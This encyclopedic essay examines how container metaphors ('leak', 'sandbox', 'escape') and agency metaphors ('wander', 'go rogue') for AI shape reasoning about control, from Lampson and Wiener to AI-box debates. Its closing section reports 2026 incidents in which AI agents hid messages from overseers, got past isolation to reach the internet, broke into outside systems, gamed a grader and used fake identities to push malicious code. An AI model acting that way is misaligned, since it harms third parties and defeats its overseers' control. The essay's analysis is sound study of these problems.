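# Container and Agency Metaphors for AI Systems, and How They Shape Reasoning about Control

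## What are container and agency metaphors?

Container metaphors and agency metaphors both describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system in terms of something more familiar. A container metaphor describes the system in terms of an inside, an outside and a boundary, as when people say that data leaks from it or that a laboratory keeps it in a box. An agency metaphor describes the system as someone who chooses and moves about, as when people say that it decides, wanders off or goes rogue. "Escape" combines both metaphors, because it implies an enclosure and something that leaves it under its own power.

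Such wording also appears in technical prose. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) summarises a report by OpenAI that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of its own research systems and of other organisations' systems. The summary contains both a barrier ("isolation") and a doer (the models that "bypassed" it). Readers will probably ask about the barrier if they picture it failing, or about what the models were after if they picture a doer.

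### Metaphor as a mapping

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson use "metaphor" broadly to mean understanding one kind of thing in terms of another, and they argue that it shapes what people do as well as how they talk. Their best-known example is argument as war. English speakers attack positions, defend claims and shoot down objections, and they also plan strategies and treat the other party as an opponent. Lakoff and Johnson ask the reader to imagine a culture that thinks of argument as a dance, in which the partners aim for a balanced performance. Its members would argue differently, and outsiders might not recognise the activity as arguing.

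*The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor* (Lakoff, 1993) describes a metaphor as a mapping, in roughly the mathematical sense, from a familiar "source" domain to a "target" domain. When people speak of love as a journey, the lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, their common goals to destinations, and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. Suppose one lover says "We're stuck." Anyone who knows about vehicles knows that stuck travellers can get the vehicle moving again, stay in it and give up on arriving, or get out. The mapping turns these into options for the couple, who can repair the relationship, stay in it without hope, or leave. An implication of a metaphor is a conclusion about the target that comes from knowledge of the source in this way.

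Lakoff distinguishes a metaphorical mapping from the expressions that use it. "Dead-end street" and "on the rocks" are two expressions of one metaphor. By the same reasoning, "leak", "spill" and "breach" are expressions of one metaphor when people use them about a computer system, because each relies on the same correspondence between the system and a vessel or an enclosure.

Mappings are partial and can hide things. Etches (1990), reviewing a later book by Johnson, repeats its example of the stress researcher Hans Selye. Thinking of the body as a machine was not exactly false, but it kept Selye from noticing some of the body's functions. He noticed them when he thought of the body as an organism that keeps itself in balance.

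### The container pattern

Johnson's *The Body in the Mind* (1987), which Etches reviewed, traces many metaphors to simple patterns in bodily experience that Johnson named image schemas, including the container. *Embodiment and conceptual structure* (Evans and Green, 2006) quotes his description of an ordinary morning, in which a person comes out of a deep sleep, climbs into a robe, walks out of the bedroom and squeezes out some toothpaste. The robe, the bedroom and the toothpaste tube are all containers, and so is sleep. A container needs only an interior, a boundary and an exterior. Describing a leak also requires contents and an opening through which they pass.

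People learn early what follows from being in a container, and the consequences are what a metaphor carries over. Mohammed (2025), in *Containment and Force Image Schema in Twain's The Celebrated Jumping Frog*, collects the ones that Johnson listed:

- A container protects its contents from forces outside.
- It limits movement and other forces inside.
- It keeps its contents more or less in one place.
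- It affects an observer's view of them, since containers can hide or display.
- Containment passes through layers. Johnson (1997), in *Embodied Meaning and Cognitive Science*, gives the rule: if A is inside B, and B is inside C, then A is inside C.

The computing term "sandbox" invites these inferences. A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program running in it can read, change or reach, so the limit on forces inside carries over well. The direction of protection is reversed, because a sandbox is usually meant to protect everything else from the program. The rule about layers is less reliable. A program may run in a sandbox on a machine that is physically part of a company's network and still have no route to any other machine in that network. The idea that contents stay in one place fits coffee much better than files, which people can copy.

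The word "in" can imply that a container holds its contents in place. English speakers say that a bulb is in a socket but not that a bottle is in its cap, though the two arrangements look alike. Evans and Green, following the linguist Claude Vandeloise, explain that the socket holds the bulb and fixes its position, whereas the cap does not do this for the bottle. Saying that a program is "in" a sandbox therefore suggests that the sandbox holds it, even if no one has checked.

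Specialists may no longer notice that "sandbox" is a metaphor. In *Sandboxes and moats* (Making Science Public, 2026), Brigitte Nerlich, who studies metaphors in science, calls the word an essentially neutral borrowing from software engineering, a plain description once explained. That seems right for engineers, who can replace the word with a list of restrictions, but newspaper readers don't have that list and must rely on the image of a box.

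How far such patterns operate in people's minds is a separate question. *The cognitive psychological reality of image schemas and their transformations* (Gibbs and Colston, 1995) reports that psychologists sometimes distrust theories based on a linguist's own intuitions. Gibbs and Colston nevertheless judge the experimental evidence for image schemas to be considerable.

### How wording makes something a doer

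Lakoff and Johnson, in an article on the structure of metaphor, count PERSON and CONTAINER among the basic concepts that people use to understand other concepts. Agency metaphors for AI draw on the concept of PERSON. Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, calls them "agential" and finds both friendly ones, such as the assistant, the tutor and the co-pilot, and sinister ones, such as the robot overlord and the genie who grants wishes in the least helpful way possible.

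"Wander" and "stray" also rely on the path, a pattern that Evans and Green describe as having a starting point, a destination and places in between. Someone who strays has left a route or a place where they belonged. Wandering suggests no particular destination. "Going rogue" suggests that a former member of the team now works against it.

Grammar alone can present something as the doer of an action. The same mishap could be reported in four ways: "The model deleted the files"; "Running the model deleted the files"; "A command from the operator, which the model passed on, deleted the files"; "The files are gone." All four may be accurate. The first uses agentive wording, in which the AI system is the grammatical doer. In the second, the doer is an event that somebody brought about; in the third, it is a person's command; and the fourth has no doer.

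The subject of a sentence is not always a doer. Evans and Green contrast "John went out of the room" with "The honey spread out." Both subjects end up beyond a boundary, but nobody thinks the honey intended to move. Verbs such as "delete" and "refuse" require a subject that acts, while "leak" and "spread" do not. Even a subject that acts may not have chosen to. "The storm destroyed the harbour" treats the storm only as a cause. "The model deleted the files" leaves open whether the model merely caused the deletion, as a storm might, or chose it, as a person might, so readers have to decide.

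*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an explanation published by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, contains both grades of agentive wording. It defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, "deciding for itself" how to achieve what users want, wording that attributes choice to the model. A notice on the same page refers to incidents in which Claude models "gained unauthorized access" to other parties' systems, which names a doer and an act but no motive.

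### What an AI agent consists of

"Agent" is an awkward word here because in ordinary English it already means someone who acts. In AI, it is a technical term for a model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs trigger actions such as running code or sending requests.

The lowest layer of an AI system is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces. The file does nothing until a computer loads it and runs a process that turns incoming text into outgoing text. More software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, surrounds that process. It supplies the instructions, reads the model's output, carries out any action the output specifies, and feeds the result back as new text, after which the cycle repeats. The actions go through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and permissions determine which actions happen automatically, which need a person's approval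 and which the software blocks.

Authors divide this arrangement differently. Anthropic lists four components (model, harness, tools and environment), with permissions that users set for each action. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving systems, separates only the weights from the fixed code around them. Gertler and colleagues acknowledge that the harness has no settled definition and propose eight components for it, including sandboxing and the permission model. In their example of a web research agent, the sandbox confines the agent to certain websites and one project folder. The permission rules let it search and read freely but require the user's approval before it signs in anywhere or uploads a file.

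When such an agent opens a file, the model process only produces text that amounts to "open this file". Code in the harness recognises the text as a request and checks it against the permissions. If the rules allow it, the code tries to open the file, and the sandbox allows or blocks the attempt. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) summarises the sequence: the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes. "The model opened the file" is fair shorthand for this, much as people say "the minister built a bridge" when others did the building.

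What the abbreviation leaves out can matter a good deal. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of programming skill in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one of 50 tasks with one harness and six with another. With so few tasks solved, the size of the gap is unreliable, but larger comparisons in the same paper show differences in the same direction. They also cite preliminary experiments that OpenAI ran after the July 2026 incident, in which the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced the research set-up with the harness and instructions of its commercial products. The figure comes from OpenAI itself and applies to only one evaluation. Still, a tendency that depends so heavily on the harness and instructions is hard to attribute to the model alone.

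*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that an agent's apparent autonomy comes from people choosing its tools, giving it passwords and deciding what it will remember. The paper therefore treats the harness as something to examine when asking who is accountable for an action. The model still matters. Anthropic locates the core capabilities there, and a harness without a model does not open files on its own.

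### Three meanings of "outside"

An agent consists of weights, a process, tools and permissions, so "the AI got out" can mean at least three things.

Saying that an AI system "escaped" can mean that someone, or some process, copied its weights to a computer beyond the operator's reach. The original file stays where it was, and whoever holds the copy can run it. It can also mean that a running process gained access to something beyond its limits and can now read files, change data or start programs on another machine. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 was of this kind. Or it can mean only that the process sent requests to other computers, as a web browser does when it opens a page. Such a request may be harmless and permitted, but it may also give the process access to the receiving machine if it carries a valid password or exploits a flaw there.

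A bird that escapes leaves an empty cage, but in each of these cases the AI system can still be in the box afterwards. Copying the weights produces a second file, gaining access extends what a process can affect without moving the process, and making a request only sends a message. The container metaphor fits software worst here, because a physical object is either inside or outside.

Harm can also occur when nothing has left the container. Gertler and colleagues distinguish failures of the sandbox from failures of permission. A properly isolated process may still destroy data in its own workspace that nobody authorised it to touch, and a strict approval rule does not protect against a process that has already got past the technical boundary. "Containment failed" describes only a sandbox failure, though people may use the phrase for both.

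### One event in four wordings

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI agent to test new pricing software overnight. The agent runs in a sandbox with one opening to the network, a server from which it may download programs. Months earlier, an engineer set that server to forward requests to any address. The test needs a supplier's price list, but the shop's copy is missing. The agent gets the list from the supplier's computer by sending requests through the download server, using a password it found in an old settings file. The last step of the test then writes trial prices back to the list's source, so by morning every wardrobe in the supplier's catalogue is priced at one euro.

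The process ran in the sandbox all night, and no one copied any weights. Its requests gave it access because the password worked. Four people might report the event as follows.

| Wording | Needs a container? | Needs an agent? | Report of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Yes | No | "Requests leaked out of the test system." |
| Escape | Yes | Yes | "The agent escaped from its sandbox." |
| Wander, go rogue | No | Yes | "The agent wandered into a supplier's computer." |
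| Malfunction | No | No | "The pricing test malfunctioned." |

The word "leaked" draws attention to the barrier and whoever built it. People who think of an incident as a leak will soon consider the engineer and the download server, which is useful, but they may overlook the password because nothing in the image of a leaking liquid corresponds to one.

The word "escaped" naturally leads people to ask who was guarding the process, whether anyone watched the logs overnight, and whether an alarm would have woken them. It also makes them worry that something is now at large. This worry is unfounded, because the staff can stop the process where they started it.

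Saying that an agent "wandered" makes people ask what it wanted, and "went rogue" makes them ask more anxiously. The question fits this event to some extent. Behaviour is goal-directed if it adapts to changed circumstances in ways that still bring about a certain result. When the shop's copy of the prices was missing, the process got the list by another route and went on with the test. This looks like goal-directed behaviour, although one night's log is thin evidence. But the goal was to finish the test, and both phrases obscure this, because "wandered" suggests aimlessness and "went rogue" suggests hostility to the shop.

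The remaining term, "malfunctioned", implies that something broke, and perhaps nothing did. The server forwarded requests as configured, the password was valid and the test ran to its end. The fault lay in what people had set the parts up to do, so an engineer who looked only for a broken component could find nothing wrong.

The table groups words by the assumptions behind them. It does not show which of the four reports is true, and a careful investigator would ask all four questions. The groups can also overlap. "Breach" is a container word, but it often brings to mind an intruder, usually from outside. Experiments are needed to test whether the question people ask first changes what they finally conclude.

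### Three senses of "responsible"

The supplier will want to know who is responsible for the one-euro wardrobes, and "responsible" has three meanings that can easily be confused in the four reports.

Being responsible can mean having caused the outcome. Here the causes include the engineer's configuration, the password in the old file, the missing price list, and the requests that the process sent. An AI system can be responsible in this sense whether or not it has an inner life, just as frost can be responsible for a burst pipe.

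Responsibility can mean deserving blame. On most accounts, someone deserves blame only if they could have known better and acted otherwise. That may be true of the engineer, or of a manager who knew about the stray password and did nothing about it. If the danger was hard to foresee, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system ever could.

It can also mean being legally liable, so that a court can order someone to pay or put things right. Liability does not have to follow blame. The shop may owe the supplier compensation under their contract even if every employee took reasonable care, and a careless employee may owe the supplier nothing.

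"The agent was responsible" is therefore true if it means that the agent was one of the causes of the damage, but contested if it means that the agent is to blame. Because the agent has no bank account, the statement doesn't help decide who should pay the supplier's invoice.

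## Where did the talk of boxes, leaks and rogue machines come from?

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), one of the first papers on programs that leak, treats a person as the culprit. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote the three-page note about using someone else's program without any reason to trust it. He calls the borrowed program the "service" and the program that uses it the "customer". A firm that runs its payroll through another company's tax calculator is in the customer's position.

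### Lampson's leak

Even if the service can read only what the customer hands over, it can do harm in two ways. It may calculate wrongly, in which case the customer can use the wrong results as evidence when claiming compensation. Or it may leak, which for Lampson means passing the customer's data to the service's owner, and the customer will usually never find out. The confinement problem is how to restrict a program so that it cannot leak. In this story, the owner wants the payroll figures and uses the program, which has no motives of its own, to get them.

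Lampson first requires that a confined program keep no memory from one use to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program is then enough to confine it. He rejects this "total isolation" as impractical because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system would break it. His second rule lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The customer has to trust the supervisor, the part of the system that runs everything else, because it cannot be confined. Trust here means only believing that the supervisor will not leak the data or help another program leak it.

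Lampson's boundary therefore consists of rules about which programs may call which, and it depends on trusting one program, the supervisor. That trust is justified only if the supervisor blocks every path by which data could get out, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every path in even a moderately complex system. A customer who finds full protection too expensive can accept a limit on how much data gets out.

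Lampson also points out that confinement is a constraint people impose on a program while it runs, not part of the program itself, so the same program can run confined one day and unconfined the next. He usually writes of data that "escape from confinement", but in one sentence a misbehaving program may be trapped because of "an attempt to escape". The image of a program as a prisoner was therefore already present in 1973, as a turn of phrase. His argument doesn't depend on it, since all his rules are about where data can go.

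### How "sandbox", "jail" and "container" became literal

Engineers later built many kinds of confinement and gave them everyday names. In 1993 Robert Wahbe and colleagues at Berkeley used "sandboxing" for a technique that alters a program's instructions so that it can write only to its own region of memory. A few years later the programming language Java made the word widely known, because web browsers ran downloaded Java programs in a "sandbox" that kept them away from the user's files. In 2000 the operating system FreeBSD added "jail", which gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine's files, users and network. "Container" became common after 2013 through the company Docker, which took the image from freight, where any ship or lorry can carry a standard steel box. Docker's selling point was that software packed in a standard way would run on any suitable machine.

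These words now have literal meanings for people who use them at work, and a student could learn them without thinking of the objects they were named after. An administrator who types "jail" is giving a command, and its manual lists what it restricts. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007), a set of slides for an introductory security course, classes sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) as forms of isolation under Lampson's problem.

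The objects these terms come from are poor guides to the software. The edge of a sandpit keeps sand in but doesn't stop a child from climbing out. A freight container is useful mainly because it can be moved. Only "jail" suggests that what is inside might be dangerous. People who don't work in software will probably think of containment when they hear that an AI system was running in a container, although the word became popular for a different reason.

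Brigitte Nerlich ran into this difficulty in April 2026, when she read a footnote in Anthropic's post about its model Claude Mythos. The footnote mentioned a browser's "process sandbox". She reports on Making Science Public that, despite her expertise in metaphor, she could not work out what "exploit", "harness" and "sandbox" meant, so she asked Claude. She concluded that a lay person must first learn some of the jargon of software engineering.

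### Wiener and Samuel argue about a genie

The language of agency has a longer history in computing, and one early dispute about it concerned draughts, or checkers. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 that *Science* published the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacks the popular opinion that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Its main example is IBM's work on a draughts program that learned by reviewing past games and changing the weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their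 maker.

The machine Wiener describes escapes control through speed, without physically going anywhere. It may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand up because the body doesn't report its own position. The people in charge of a machine may likewise have a working off switch and not know that they need it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that it should have stopped six months earlier. None of this requires a machine that wants anything, and Wiener advises people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

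Some of his images go further, such as the clever Greek slave who dominated a duller Roman master, and the genie of the *Arabian Nights*, who has vowed to destroy the fisherman who releases him by breaking Solomon's seal. The genie is a prisoner with intentions, so Wiener's use of him combines the container and the agent 13 years before Lampson's note. Wiener tells the story to illustrate how literal-minded magic is, but it doesn't really do so, because the danger comes from the genie's malice. "The Monkey's Paw", which he also tells, illustrates the point very well, because a father wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money for his son's death.

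Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, he says, nothing comes out that has not been put in. Any intentions the machine seems to show belong to the programmer, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules that the programmer specified. Samuel argues that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

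The two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel denies that the machine has a will, but Wiener's argument about speed doesn't need one. Wiener insists that the machine can surprise its maker, which can be true even if everything in it came from the maker. Samuel put in a rule for adjusting the weights, but he had not worked out the resulting weights beforehand. "Put in" can cover both what a programmer chose and everything that follows from the choice, including what nobody foresaw. The two are closer on responsibility than their tone suggests, since both trace the machine's purpose back to people.

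Samuel's position is harder to hold for current AI models, because training produces their weights from enormous amounts of data and no programmer specifies the rules by which a model gets from an instruction to the intermediate steps. Samuel did not soften towards Wiener's article. In his comments in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he still contrasted it with an essay of Wiener's that he found level-headed.

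Newspapers paid less attention to the argument about timing. The summary printed under Wiener's title in *Science* described machines developing unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". A press clipping about him that appears in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* has the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", which leaves out the rates and the programmers and presents the machines as evil.

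### Dijkstra's fines

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected to this sort of language even among specialists. In *The fruits of misunderstanding*, Dijkstra (1983) considered anthropomorphism the worst of the misleading metaphors in computing. He kept seeing programs described as "trying" to do things, "wanting" things and "knowing" things. His main objection was that programmers who think of a program as a person will imagine it acting one step at a time and check it by following particular runs, but a program of any size has far too many possible runs to check this way.

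Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove things about all the runs of a program from its text, and he believed that thinking of the program as a little person stopped them. *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) illustrates this kind of proof with a puzzle. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from an 8-by-8 board, and the question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But if the board is coloured like a chessboard, every domino covers one white and one black square. The missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This rules out every arrangement without trying any of them.

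Dijkstra (1985), in *On anthropomorphism in science*, illustrates how strong the habit of anthropomorphism is with a meeting of the Royal Netherlands Academy at which about a hundred scientists watched a film of amoebae. They were bored until one amoeba began to divide. The halves pulled at the thread between them, and when it broke the whole room sighed with relief. The audience had seen grey blots as two individuals who "wanted" to escape. Dijkstra argues that once people describe a thing in human terms, they lose control over which human connotations come with the description.

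Dijkstra objected to the word "bug" because it suggests a creature that sneaked in while the programmer was looking the other way. He proposed saying "error" instead, which puts the blame on the programmer who made it. He also suggested that university departments fine people for speaking of programs or equipment as if they were human: a quarter for undergraduates, two quarters for graduate students and five dollars for faculty. He estimated that the first semester's fines would pay for two scholarships.

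Dijkstra was a polemicist and offered no measurements of the harm. In the 1983 essay he catches himself calling the trees in his garden "restless", which suggests that fines would not have stopped people from talking this way. His remedy was for programmers to prove from a program's text how it would behave. It has no ready counterpart for a large AI model, because nobody can yet prove from the model's weights how it will behave in general. The point about "bug" still holds, because it depends only on the observation that a word can lead people to blame an imaginary culprit for a real person's mistake.

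### The Wanderer that stayed where it was

In the 1990s computer scientists adopted "agent", a word for someone who acts, as the name for a kind of software. Not everyone saw the need for a new name. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* begins with a conversation its writers kept having, in which a colleague says that agents sound just like computer programs and asks how they differ. One definition required an autonomous agent to act on its surroundings "in pursuit of its own agenda". UKOLN, a British centre for digital libraries, quoted that definition in an account of the robots then collecting pages from the World Wide Web.

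Martijn Koster, who maintained a widely used set of pages about these robots, listed three meanings of "agent" in *The Web Robots FAQ*. The first was a program that helps a user with a task such as choosing a product. The second was a "user-agent", the technical name for software such as a web browser. The third was a program that actually travelled from one computer to another and decided when to move, such as those written for General Magic's Telescript system. Few people had these travelling programs, which could move only between special servers.

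The best-known wanderer of the period, the World Wide Web Wanderer, stayed where its author ran it and requested pages from other sites. Matthew Gray, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the spring of 1993 to find new sites while the Web was still small. It surveyed the Web regularly from June 1993 to January 1996, and its counts became a record of how fast the Web was growing, as Gray (1996) recalls in *Credits and Background*. A web robot requests a page, picks out the links on it, requests the pages they lead to, and repeats the process. In *Robots in the Web*, Koster (1995) complained that "spider" and "wanderer" give "the false impression that the robot itself moves", and explained that a robot is a single software system that retrieves information from remote sites. Koster was describing web robots in general, but the description fits what Gray says of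 his program.

A program can cause trouble on another computer without moving to it. In the week Koster was writing, a robot sent his server 170 requests one after another, and the server crashed after running well for weeks. The requests were ordinary ones that any browser makes. Robot writers settled on a text file called robots.txt, in which a site's owner states which parts robots should avoid. Koster also wrote guidelines for robot writers. Complying with the file was voluntary, though there was considerable public pressure to do so. Control therefore depended on programmers being willing to make their robots obey the file.

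Writers used the livelier words anyway. In his list of names, Koster says that a spider is the same as a robot "but sounds cooler in the press". Gray had called the Wanderer the first "automated" agent on the Web, but a short biography, *Background for Matthew Gray*, calls it the first "autonomous" one. Even a manual for engineers, O'Reilly's *Web Robots*, describes robots that wander from site to site, "seemingly with minds of their own". According to the popular site History Computer, early versions of the program "ran rampant through the web". The word "rampant" makes a program that runs without someone at the keyboard sound like an animal that nobody can catch.

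"Rogue" had also changed meaning long before computers. In Tudor England a rogue was a vagrant, and the law punished rogues and vagabonds together. The word later took on a sense of menace, and English speakers used it for an elephant that lived apart from its herd and was dangerous to meet.

### Someone in the box

In the same spring that Gray wrote his Wanderer, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was inherently impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only a limited data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly. At that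 ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually get free.

The thought experiment takes Wiener's gap between fast machines and slow people, adds confinement, and puts the reader in the machine's place. It works because anyone locked up at home would want to leave, whereas Lampson's service had nothing to gain from getting out. But whether a machine would want to leave is part of what needs to be shown, and the thought experiment assumes that it would.

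Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, turned the same dispute into a game in 2002. People kept telling him that a superhuman AI would be safe in sealed hardware if it could communicate only with its programmers, since they could always refuse to let it out. He replied that the AI would persuade them to, and offered to play the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk with him by text for at least two hours and could refuse to let him out for any reason or none. Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper didn't let him out. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, both let him out.

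What was said in these two games has never been made public. Beforehand, the players agreed only on a minimum time and secrecy. The protocol Yudkowsky wrote afterwards forbids both players to reveal anything but the result unless both consent. Readers were baffled, and one quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible* concluded that either the tests were faked or Yudkowsky was some kind of evil genius. Strangers then began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars, and he played three more games. According to his account in the encyclopaedia entry *AI-box experiment*, he won the first, lost the other two and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

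Yudkowsky called the first results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the description also fits the full record of three wins in five games against self-selected opponents. The wins count against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse is certain to keep refusing. They don't show how a superhuman machine would behave, because a man who was trying to win played the machine. The game also didn't test a box in the engineer's sense, since the box was a private chat channel and the barrier was another person's decision. Yudkowsky's protocol rules out victory by trickery by requiring the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily, whereas Lampson's customer never agrees to a leak and seldom hears of one.

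The philosopher David Chalmers brought the word "leak" back in 2009. In a talk described in *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he said he thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to machines far more intelligent than people. He proposed running it inside simulated worlds, which would also make it easier to control. The simulations were to have "no red pills", an allusion to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill shows the hero that his world is a simulation. Leakproofing therefore meant keeping knowledge of the real world out of the simulation as well as keeping its inhabitants inside. Complete leakproofing has the same difficulty that Lampson found with total isolation. If nothing comes out of the simulated world, nobody can learn from it, and there is little reason to build it.

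Chalmers was less hopeful when he wrote the idea up in *The Singularity* (2010). He thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence to a virtual world: "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." The main worry in the talk had been that the world would leak, but here he describes the superintelligence as an agent that might want to escape.

Two works from Oxford then made boxing a standard topic. One was *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They reviewed methods of controlling it and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. To be useful, an oracle's answers have to reach people, who then act on them.

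In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided methods of control into two groups. "Capability control" limits what a system can do, and includes both physical boxing and restrictions on the flow of information. "Motivation selection" shapes its goals. These groups correspond roughly to the container and agency metaphors. Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary measure at best, unless people planned to keep a superintelligence "bottled up forever", as Solomon had tried to do with the genie.

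## How do laboratories, journalists and the public use these metaphors?

### What people compare AI with

People in the United States commonly compare AI to a tool, but also to a thief, a brain or a god. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people to complete the sentence "AI is like ___." They recruited about 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each month's sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. After quality checks, which included removing 276 answers that resembled ChatGPT's too closely, they had almost 11,800 metaphors. A program sorted most of these by meaning into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 common metaphors.

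They also wanted to know how human each metaphor made AI sound, and used an automatic measure, AnthroScore. A language model reads the metaphor with the word "AI" blanked out. It estimates how probable it is that the missing word is "he" or "she", and how probable it is that the word is "it". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second:

score = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

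If the model gave "he or she" a probability of 0.6 and "it" a probability of 0.2, the ratio would be 3 and the score about 1.1. A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher."

Over the period, the measure of human-likeness rose by 34%. Warmth, meaning how friendly and well-meaning the metaphors made AI sound, rose by 41%. The metaphors and their scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in how willing they were to use it. "God", "brain" and "thief" were the most informative metaphors, and people who chose "thief" trusted AI less. The survey doesn't show whether the metaphor or the distrust came first, because someone who already distrusts AI may choose "thief" to express it.

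The survey question also prompts people for a noun, so they may answer "thief" or "library" but are unlikely to answer "leaked" or "got loose". The responses therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether people think of AI as a person, but very little about their use of container metaphors. AnthroScore has the same limitation, because the pronoun "it" applies to containers and other objects alike.

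Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced AnthroScore, a measure of how much a text describes its subject as human, in 2024 and applied it to 15 years of research papers and to news coverage of them. Human-like descriptions became more common in the papers, and were most common in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they cited. One likely reason is that a headline writer has about ten words, and "AI" followed by something a person might do is the shortest way to supply a subject and a verb.

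### The incidents of 2026

The security incidents of 2026 gave laboratories and journalists specific events to describe, mostly from tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Testers switch off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to find out the most a model can do. In a common test called "capture the flag", an agent has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

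On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent attacking its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. While working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers.

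OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The trouble began during training in May. OpenAI had cut many of the agents off from the internet and from one another, but it let them install software through an internal server. Agents began to leave each other messages on that server, and from 26 May they also used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the server down, and those leading the response did not know about the messages. Staff rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had found new ways to message each other and reach the internet.

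Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, and then into more of OpenAI's research network. A security alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they carried on because they had read online that the grader also checked how a solution was found, which OpenAI's version did not do.

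The announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the review had found cases of Claude models breaking into the systems of three organisations. All three cases involved tests built by the firm Irregular, and each time Anthropic had wrongly told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access.

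- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped program in a public software library. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

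In September, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other parties' systems after it could not abort its task. This happened before the July attack, which Hugging Face's chief executive called "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

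The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its own case on 4 August. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models and, unlike Irregular, deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

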